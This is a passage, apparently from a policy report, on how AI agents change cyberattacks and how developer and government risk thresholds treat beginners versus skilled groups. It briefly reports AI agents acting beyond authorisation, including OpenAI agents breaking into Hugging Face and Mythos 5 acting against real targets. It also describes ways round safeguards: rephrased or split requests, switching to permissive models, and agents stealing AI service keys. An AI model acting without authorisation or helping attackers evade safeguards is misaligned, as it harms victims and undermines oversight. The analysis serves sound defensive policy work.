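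RAND's trial had the comparison group that these reports lack, but no real victims, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

Investigators could get closer to the missing comparison by tracking the same attackers over time. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts. If a group's membership stayed the same and its monthly number of victims rose sharply soon after it adopted AI agents, that would be better evidence of a scale effect than a single month with many victims. Investigators would still have to rule out other causes, such as a newly discovered flaw in widely used software.

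An attacker's skill is even harder to judge afterwards. Claude graded the 832 attackers partly from their prompts and tools, but an attacker can have another model write both, so they may not reflect the attacker's own skill. AWS could at least use the FortiGate attacker's own record of failures.

The reports also cover only detected attackers. A more careful attacker than the one AWS investigated would be less likely to appear in such a report, and one who runs an open-weight model on private machines would never appear in Anthropic's data. The published cases may therefore make AI-assisted attackers look less competent than they are. But selecting the most notable cases makes attackers look more successful than they are, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

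Finally, the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos. So none of the cases above shows what an attacker could do with a model like those that completed Zero Energy.

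## The attackers named in developers' and governments' thresholds

AI developers have to decide how strongly to protect a new model before they know who will try to misuse it. Many have therefore set thresholds, stated levels of capability or risk at which they add protections, restrict access or stop development. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most of its members' cyber thresholds describe either a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out whole attacks without human help. A model that meets neither description could still greatly increase the number of attacks a skilled group runs.

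### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

That definition rules out most individual attackers. At SaferAI's figure of $650,000 for the average recovery cost, causing even $100 billion of damage would take about 150,000 successful ransomware attacks. A beginner with one target matters under this framework only if the target is something like a power grid, or if there are very many such beginners.

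A model reaches OpenAI's High cyber threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". According to OpenAI, a model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI is concerned about a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which implies attackers who already know how to attack but lack time. The company's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons explicitly mentions "novice" actors, but neither of its cyber thresholds specifies an attacker.

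OpenAI's tests match the wording of its High threshold poorly. To assess whether models had reached High, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws, and an internal set of CTF challenges. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. Those scores are a reasonable cause for caution, but they don't measure how many more operations a group could run. CVE-Bench better matches the part of the threshold about exploiting flaws, though it doesn't measure the volume of operations either.

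OpenAI once had a measure that suited the wording better. Under its 2023 draft framework, a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on important hacking tasks, for example by saving them time. This would have measured a scale effect directly, but OpenAI would have had to time skilled people with and without the model. OpenAI later removed the measure, for reasons that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) could not establish in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a comparison from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

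The word "existing" creates another problem. If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, this year's model cannot remove it again, however dangerous it is. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, but the cyber threshold has no such baseline date.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. Almost anyone can state a general goal, so the second condition covers beginners as well as governments. At this level, OpenAI worries about how much damage a single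 actor could do, for example by hacking military or industrial systems.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model, Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. It published most of its evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By then it had retired the two tests for the High level because models were solving nearly everything in them.

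The table shows three of the new tests for which OpenAI gives results for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What the model works on | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | 262 finished programs without source code | 99.2% solved | 68.7% solved |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, almost all based on unknown flaws | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |

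The SRE-Bench figures count a program as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Irregular ran FrontierCyber, and OpenAI ran the other two.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspects that published flaws in Astra's training data inflated this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. The company built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

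The most relevant tests used a widely deployed browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas or steering its research. After 29 hours, it broke out of the protections in a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's defences. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, and it did so in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

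These tests match the first condition fairly well, though how well depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. Two products are not many, although a browser and an operating system can each run on an enormous number of machines. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI has withheld the names of the two products because some systems may still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected the products were. OpenAI's public summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than working without human intervention.

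The second condition has less support. Irregular's long scenarios are the best evidence for it in the system card, and AISI's results on Zero Energy came out only in December. But OpenAI needed to establish only one of the two conditions.

None of the published tests measured how many operations an attacker could run; they counted flaws, programs and challenges. In the browser and operating-system tests, Astra could use up to 64 sub-agents at once, but they all worked on the same product. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each Astra success cost about a third as much in computing as a GPT-5.6 Sol success. That would help an attacker limited mainly by computing costs, but the tests did not record how much operator time each success would require.

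The missing number hardly matters for some attackers. One of the three catastrophes OpenAI considers is a worm that spreads through a widely used system. Halstead and Righetti's analysis suggests that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing the exploit, and the browser and operating-system tests measured whether Astra could do that by itself. The results are therefore highly relevant to an attacker who needs one very good exploit, but have little bearing on a ransomware gang that needs to break into 500 companies. The other two catastrophes are the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the international financial system, either of which could also result from a single operation.

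Internally, OpenAI also assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs for each catastrophe, and it considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller groups. The system card does not give these results separately. OpenAI's safeguards also address volume. For instance, users outside a vetted access programme face restrictions on using many agents to search for flaws at scale.

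The evidence for a later model has the same gap. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These counts do not measure how many victims an attacker could reach. One exploit for an unknown flaw might be enough to attack thousands of organisations, and the other 587 might add few victims until defenders fixed the first flaw.

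eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. The Astra system card still used the 2025 conditions.

### What Google DeepMind's single level changed

The original 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and another for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The first level required a test of the model alone, while the second required an experiment with amateurs, or at least a good argument about what amateurs lack.

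Version 3.0, which Jackson and colleagues quote, has a single "cyber uplift" level. A model reaches that level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". "Scale" here means the size of the harm, which could come from one disastrous attack or thousands of smaller ones.

The new wording covers cases that the 2024 wording missed. Suppose a model lets twenty experienced ransomware groups attack ten times as many companies, with people still supervising every operation. Under the 2024 wording, the model would have reached neither level, because the attacks were not fully automated and the attackers were not amateurs. Under version 3.0, it would reach the level if the added harm was large enough, because expected harm can reflect both skill substitution and a scale effect.

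But the 2024 levels were easier to test. If a model repeatedly completed attacks on weak networks by itself, Google DeepMind had fairly direct evidence on the first level. It now has to estimate how much harm would follow, which depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as how many groups want to attack more often. Outsiders also learn less from an announcement that a model has reached the current level, because it could mean that the model makes amateurs dangerous or experts faster.

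### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 mentioned models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but Jackson and colleagues list this capability without a risk level. Version 3, from February 2026, has four categories of catastrophic risk, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

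Anthropic's next report, in August, followed the same structure. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that the company's report has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive hacking, although hacking influenced many of its other conclusions. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" mainly because of a British test in which its Mythos 5 model acted against real targets on the internet.

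Anthropic restricted a model because of cyber risk even though it had no threshold for that risk. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company judged that the model's hacking ability had advanced considerably. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic limited the model to invited users and later released the same weights to the public as Fable 5, with broader filters against misuse. But outsiders had no published standard for judging whether Anthropic had acted early enough or for predicting what it would do with its next model.

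Anthropic also describes levels of cyber risk in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but does not explicitly call them thresholds there. Jackson and colleagues report that these levels take account of how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it AI automates.

### Thresholds that specify an attacker

Some other developers are more specific about who the attacker is. The table uses the wordings that Jackson and colleagues collected.

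| Developer | Attacker in the wording | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | The attacker can find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | The attacker can carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | The first can exploit major flaws, and the second can use new strategies on hardened targets |
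| Magic | A malicious expert | Finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure costs at least ten times less |
| Magic | A talented computer science undergraduate | Three months and $1 million of computing give a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |

Amazon's threshold concerns AI substituting for an attacker's skill, and the most direct test would be an uplift study with people at the skill level it specifies. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, comes closest to a full attacker profile, since it specifies skill, time and money. Its condition for experts concerns cost. Lower costs could produce a scale effect if the expert used the savings to attack more targets, but an expert who wanted to destroy one power station would only spend less doing so.

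Meta starts from outcomes, the first of which is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows good security practice, at much less than the black-market price or in a short time. The price comparison suits an attacker with money, who could otherwise hire the necessary skill. However, Jackson and colleagues list the ability for this outcome as reliably solving complex capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at a professional level. A cyber range with active defenders would match the outcome much more closely.

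Meta's second outcome is the discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days before defenders can fix them. The ability listed for it, finding and exploiting flaws in real, complex software, fits well. The third outcome, widespread economic damage from automated scams, is about scale, but the listed ability is completing long tasks with web tools. A model might run one scam perfectly but need so much human attention that a criminal could not run thousands.

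### Scale in the European code

Governments have mostly left the exact cut-offs to developers. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It counts cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The risk includes both lower barriers for attackers and a greater impact from their operations, for example through attack scaling.

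The code thus covers both beginners and capable teams, which most company thresholds do not do explicitly, but it sets no number for either. Developers define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. A developer that took the code's mention of scaling seriously would measure operator hours or yield across many targets, but it could also reason from a single completed intrusion and leave the rest to expert judgement.

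California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. This law, too, lets the developer choose what to measure.

### Berkeley's proposal for probabilistic thresholds

Jackson and colleagues found several shared weaknesses in the thresholds. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed definition. Developers often compare a new model with earlier AI, so each model can look like a small step even if the total increase in risk since the first is large. The thresholds concentrate on new and spectacular attacks, although ordinary ones may become more damaging first. Developers also rarely explain whether they are assessing the model as used by a novice or by an expert.

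The researchers also object to treating a threshold as a sharp line between safety and danger. They propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network. In this diagram, each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can complete an intrusion, and each link represents how one thing affects the probability of another. New evidence about any point changes the estimates for the others. The researchers illustrate the approach with phishing, separating effects such as more convincing messages, better personalisation and greater volume.

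An invented example shows how such a network could treat skill and scale separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can complete intrusions alone. If it can, there is a 20% chance that a gang could run hundreds of intrusions at once. The chance of a disastrous campaign within a year is 30% if the gang can do this, 5% if the model can only complete single intrusions, and 1% if it cannot complete any. The overall chance of such a campaign is then 5.5%.

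If a cyber range shows that the model can complete intrusions, the estimate rises to 10%. If a scale test then shows that a gang could run hundreds of intrusions at once, the estimate rises to 30%; if the test shows that a gang could not, the estimate falls to 5%. With a threshold of 15%, the range result alone would not trigger extra protections, but a positive scale test after it would. Evaluators can use the network to see which test is worth running next.

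The main difficulty is finding the numbers. Nobody has published a scale test, and the experts in SaferAI's study disagreed sharply about how many more attacks AI would lead to. A developer could reach almost any conclusion by changing the 20% or the 30%. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds more direct than capability thresholds but hard to apply reliably, which is one reason most developers prefer capability thresholds. A probabilistic threshold also still needs a cut-off, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model. Its advantage is that critics could see the assumptions and challenge them one at a time.

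### Whether a threshold should specify an attacker

The best argument for leaving the attacker out of a threshold is that developers don't control who uses a model's abilities. A threshold that mentioned only novices would miss the experienced gang, and one that mentioned only experts would miss the FortiGate attacker. Either could also miss attacks that no person ordered, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by the model as a danger separate from misuse that its safeguards must cover, and a threshold based on what the model can do applies to both.

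Another argument for testing a model alone is that a developer can do it within days or weeks, whereas testing people takes much longer. A literal test of Magic's threshold for undergraduates would last three months and could cost $1 million in computing for each participant. By then, the developer might have a more capable model ready to release.

The argument against leaving the attacker unnamed is that readers supply their own. Jackson and colleagues classify the Google DeepMind and Meta thresholds as concerning highly skilled attackers, although the wordings they quote mention none. The Frontier Model Forum, which reviewed many of the same thresholds, concluded that developers focus mainly on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. If specialists cannot agree on whom a threshold concerns, a developer can present almost any impressive result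 as evidence that a model has reached it, or any weak one as evidence that it has not.

The Frontier Model Forum asks whether a small amount of help to a very large number of novices should count as much as a large amount of help to one group, a related question that general wording leaves open. The expected harm could be equal, but a developer that tests one user at a time would notice only the large amount of help to one group.

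The choice of protections also depends on the attacker. Refusals may stop a beginner who does not know how to rephrase a request or divide it into harmless-looking parts. A skilled team can do both, and may need the model for only a few steps. To limit how many operations such a team runs, a developer could check customers' identities, look for patterns across accounts or cap the number of agents working at once. To set a sensible cap, the developer would need to estimate how many agents one operator can usefully direct, and none of the tests offered for the High or Critical ratings provides that estimate.

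## Whether full autonomy removes the difference between the two kinds of test

If a model needs nothing from its user except a goal, a developer may not have to decide whether its threshold describes a beginner or an expert. Both could give the model the same goal and get the same intrusion, and either could do so a thousand times. One successful test would then be evidence about both skill and scale.

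### From a one-line goal to any number of intrusions

The argument that full autonomy removes the difference between the two kinds of test starts with a model that completes an intrusion from a one-line goal. Anyone can write such a goal, so a beginner is no longer held back by a lack of skill. Starting another copy of the agent takes only money, so a team can continue even when its members have no more hours to give. In the operator-time formula, AI's share of the work reaches 100%, the hours per target fall to zero, and the ceiling disappears for every attacker.

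Zero Energy and RAND's retest support the first two steps, because the agents in both received only simple instructions. Criminals now work in a similar way using ARTEX, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

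The security company Check Point could observe some of these users because ten had left their ARTEX databases open to the internet. Most set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign pursued 292 objectives and produced more than 400,000 agent messages with no further instructions. No published test has come as close to an autonomous campaign as this one did.

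The American cybersecurity agency CISA describes only a scale effect. It says such programs let attackers reach more organisations faster, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they look for (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the alert). The FBI could still be right about beginners, since an old method may be new to the person using it. But the FBI's list of known ARTEX users includes two groups that investigators link to China, which are hardly beginners. The public evidence that these programs increase the number of operations is therefore better than the evidence that they enable new attackers.

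The argument fails if the user still has to supply something that beginners lack. Candidates include access to an unprotected model, money, infrastructure, a choice of targets, the judgement to recognise false success, and a way to profit from the result.

### Access to an unprotected model

AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards for Zero Energy, so the result applies to people who can obtain an equally capable model without safeguards. When AISI published the result in December 2026, those people were OpenAI's staff, approved testers, and anyone who had stolen the model or got past its safeguards. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and users need separate vetting for its cyber functions.

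For hosted models, access still separates weak attackers from capable ones, because some attackers are much better than others at evading safeguards. OpenAI tested its models on requests designed to get round their cyber restrictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, and they count requests, not attackers. A skilled group that keeps trying will probably get through more often than these rates suggest, and a beginner less often. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk.

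An attacker can also get around safeguards by switching models. In the databases Check Point read, safeguards intervened only while one operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The safeguards probably left the attacker with a weaker model, but they did not end the campaign. Their value therefore depends on how far the best unprotected models lag behind the best protected ones.

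In July 2026, AISI estimated that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges, the tests most relevant to autonomy. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on CTF challenges and almost seven on ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on CTF challenges, and on one range, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking ability or because they could not sustain a long task.

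GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If a lag of four to seven months also applied to the Astra models, an open-weight equal would appear between January and April 2027, and an equal of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. With the older ten-month lag, the dates would be July and September. All of these dates are consistent with the forecast by the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who puts the lag at four to six months and expects comparable open-weight models during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

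AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, gives some indication. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But by then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven runs out of ten. On 41 known browser flaws, they achieved the most serious kind of exploit 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. An open model can therefore repeat a closed model's result within months and still be far less reliable, which matters most to an attacker who gets only one chance.

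Developers and governments could also lengthen the lag. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. On the company's own test, which nobody else has verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the change (The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The change doubled the failure rate, but the new model still did better than its predecessor. China has also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. These measures may slow the spread of hacking abilities, but one developer that ignores them could undo much of that, because nobody can recall published weights.

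*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstates how little limits on access to the leading closed models now matter. A delay of several months gives defenders time to use the better model first and makes beginners wait, though a state might steal a closed model or train its own. A result obtained with safeguards off therefore describes what the best-placed attackers could do now, and is a forecast of what everyone else could do the following year.

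### Money, servers and secrecy

In 2025, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, because they had the investment, training data and expertise. Investment looks much less important when the median cost of breaking through Zero Energy is $168. In one ARTEX campaign, agents worked for about two weeks against ten services that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. Check Point put the cost of the models at $700 to $1,500, according to *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web, 2026).

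Having more money therefore gives an attacker who wants only one victim little advantage. It still matters to an attacker who wants to make thousands of attempts or needs an expensive model. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 and thought the model too expensive for hackers to run. Even a model that is free to download needs expensive hardware, whether bought or rented.

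Some attackers avoid paying for the AI they use. Amazon observed ARTEX agents stealing login keys for AI services, then running on those keys while they searched for more (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). If beginners can run such a scheme, a lack of money will not limit them for long. But whoever sets it up has to keep it running while AI companies cancel the stolen keys.

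Infrastructure separates attackers more clearly, because careless ones expose their operations through it. The ten ARTEX users who exposed their databases revealed their instructions, models and results. In the DeepSeek case investigated by Unit 42, the attacker's agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). A skilled operator might have noticed the mistake, but a beginner who leaves the servers to an agent may not know to check them.

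We can't tell from these cases how common such mistakes are, since investigators learned of the cases through the mistakes. They do show that an agent able to attack other people's computers may be bad at protecting its user's. Neither AISI's ranges nor RAND's challenges penalise an agent for leaving evidence that leads to the person who started it.

### Targets, false success and profit

Choosing victims used to take a lot of work, much of which agents can now do. In the Unit 42 case, the investigators estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes. It examined 84 installations of one product, found one that looked vulnerable and failed to break in. None of the autonomous attacks succeeded. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

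When an attacker will accept any victim, the agent can choose the target, so target selection does little to separate beginners from experts. An espionage unit, however, has to know which organisation holds the information its government wants. That takes knowledge of the world outside the network. A beginner with a grudge against a former employer also has such knowledge, at least about that employer.

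Recognising false success is harder to delegate. The campaign with 292 objectives was meant to steal cryptocurrency. The agents reported 230 security findings over four days, but the attacker earned nothing. The agents sometimes took a normal server reply as proof that they had stolen the money. The operator needed no expertise to recognise the failure, because anyone can see that no money has arrived. Working out why the agents had failed and giving them a better instruction would have taken more expertise.

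Other ARTEX users got large hauls of mostly useless material. The iPhone campaign yielded more than 300 certificates for signing apps, of which three met the attacker's requirements. Check Point's cost estimate implies about $230 to $500 per usable certificate. In a second campaign, agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login details for a mobile game. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests that about 6,000 of the full set were usable. Software can do this sorting when there is a simple test, such as whether a login works, but there is no such test for which of 10,000 stolen documents matters to a spy.

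An attacker who gains access still has to turn it into money. Police in Seoul arrested seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, and say the group used AI tools on 60 of its targets (*Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, The Korea Times, 2026). The group demanded 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 victims. Only one company paid, handing over about $226, according to Cybernews' *High risk, no reward*.

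The alleged leader had taught himself to hack and had worked in penetration testing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that his extensive use of generative AI from August greatly increased the scale of the operation. The group also recruited people online to phone victims' employees and press for payment. With AI, the group apparently carried out more break-ins than it could make money from. Police caught all seven suspects within four months of opening their investigation.

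So attackers do differ in their ability to make a profit, but not because of technical skill. An established ransomware gang has a reputation that victims fear, practised negotiators and ways to move money. A newcomer with an excellent agent has none of these. But an attack that earns the criminal little can still do harm, as it did to the Korean victims who lost their data, and attackers who want revenge or publicity don't need to make money.

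### One result read for three attackers

The Zero Energy result means something different for each of three attackers.

For an unskilled individual, the largest uncertainty used to be whether they could do the technical work inside a network. The result greatly reduces that uncertainty, provided they can get a model as good as GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards and already have a way in. It only slightly reduces the uncertainty about getting in, because the router error helped the models. It also doesn't show whether a beginner could set up the agent, give it a sensible goal and avoid exposing themselves. The most useful next test would be a randomised trial in which beginners do all of this themselves, starting outside the network, with a model they could realistically obtain.

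For a criminal group of ten that already knows how to break into ordinary companies, the result moderately reduces the uncertainty about whether an agent can replace an experienced operator for many continuous hours. The reduction would be greater if Zero Energy resembled the group's usual victims, but it had better security than many real companies, and a gang can skip a difficult target. The result provides almost no evidence about how many companies the group could extort in a month. The scale test proposed earlier would help most with that question.

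A state espionage unit probably has people who could have broken into Zero Energy by hand, so the result adds little evidence about whether the unit could enter such a network. It is stronger evidence of how much expert time the unit could save, since a model did the research as well as the routine work. It provides no evidence on whether the unit could stay hidden, since no security team was watching. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, though that helps only if defenders react in time. The unit would learn most from a run of several weeks against an active security team, in which the model succeeds only if it takes the right documents unnoticed.

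That last reading assumes a unit with one important target, but some state-linked groups behave more like the gang. In an ARTEX attack that Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, the attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a single software supplier. The security company Huntress found that at least 162 were compromised. For a group like this, the scale test may be more informative than the test of secrecy.

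### A difference of staff, money and secrecy

The argument for merging the two kinds of test is right that an attacker's own hacking skill matters much less once a model does all the technical work from a short goal and anyone can run it without safeguards. A test of the model alone then covers most of what an experiment with beginners would have measured about that work. Zero Energy and the open-weight lag suggest that this could become true of many poorly defended networks during 2027.

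Even if agents do all the hacking, the number of victims an attacker can handle may still depend on staff. Suppose each victim takes a person five hours of checking, phone calls and negotiation (an invented figure). One person working 40 hours a week can handle eight victims a week, and a group of ten can handle 80, whether or not any of them could have broken in by hand. The beginner and the criminal group then differ in staff rather than skill.

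Expertise was also for sale before agents became autonomous. The NDTV report describes a Chinese company of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for roughly $44,500 to $74,000. A successful run on Zero Energy cost less than 1% of that. The software's buyers still had to run their own campaigns, so the two purchases are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests how far the price of expertise could fall. Everyone would benefit from the lower price, but the groups with the most staff and the best-hidden servers could make the most use of it. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI, even with models much weaker than Astra.

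Agents may take over more of the remaining work. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 already had it analyse victims' finances and write the demands. If agents could also negotiate and launder the proceeds reliably, an operation would depend less on the size of its staff and more on money and secrecy. Nobody has tested agents on that whole sequence, and the seven suspects in Seoul still had to hire people to make phone calls.
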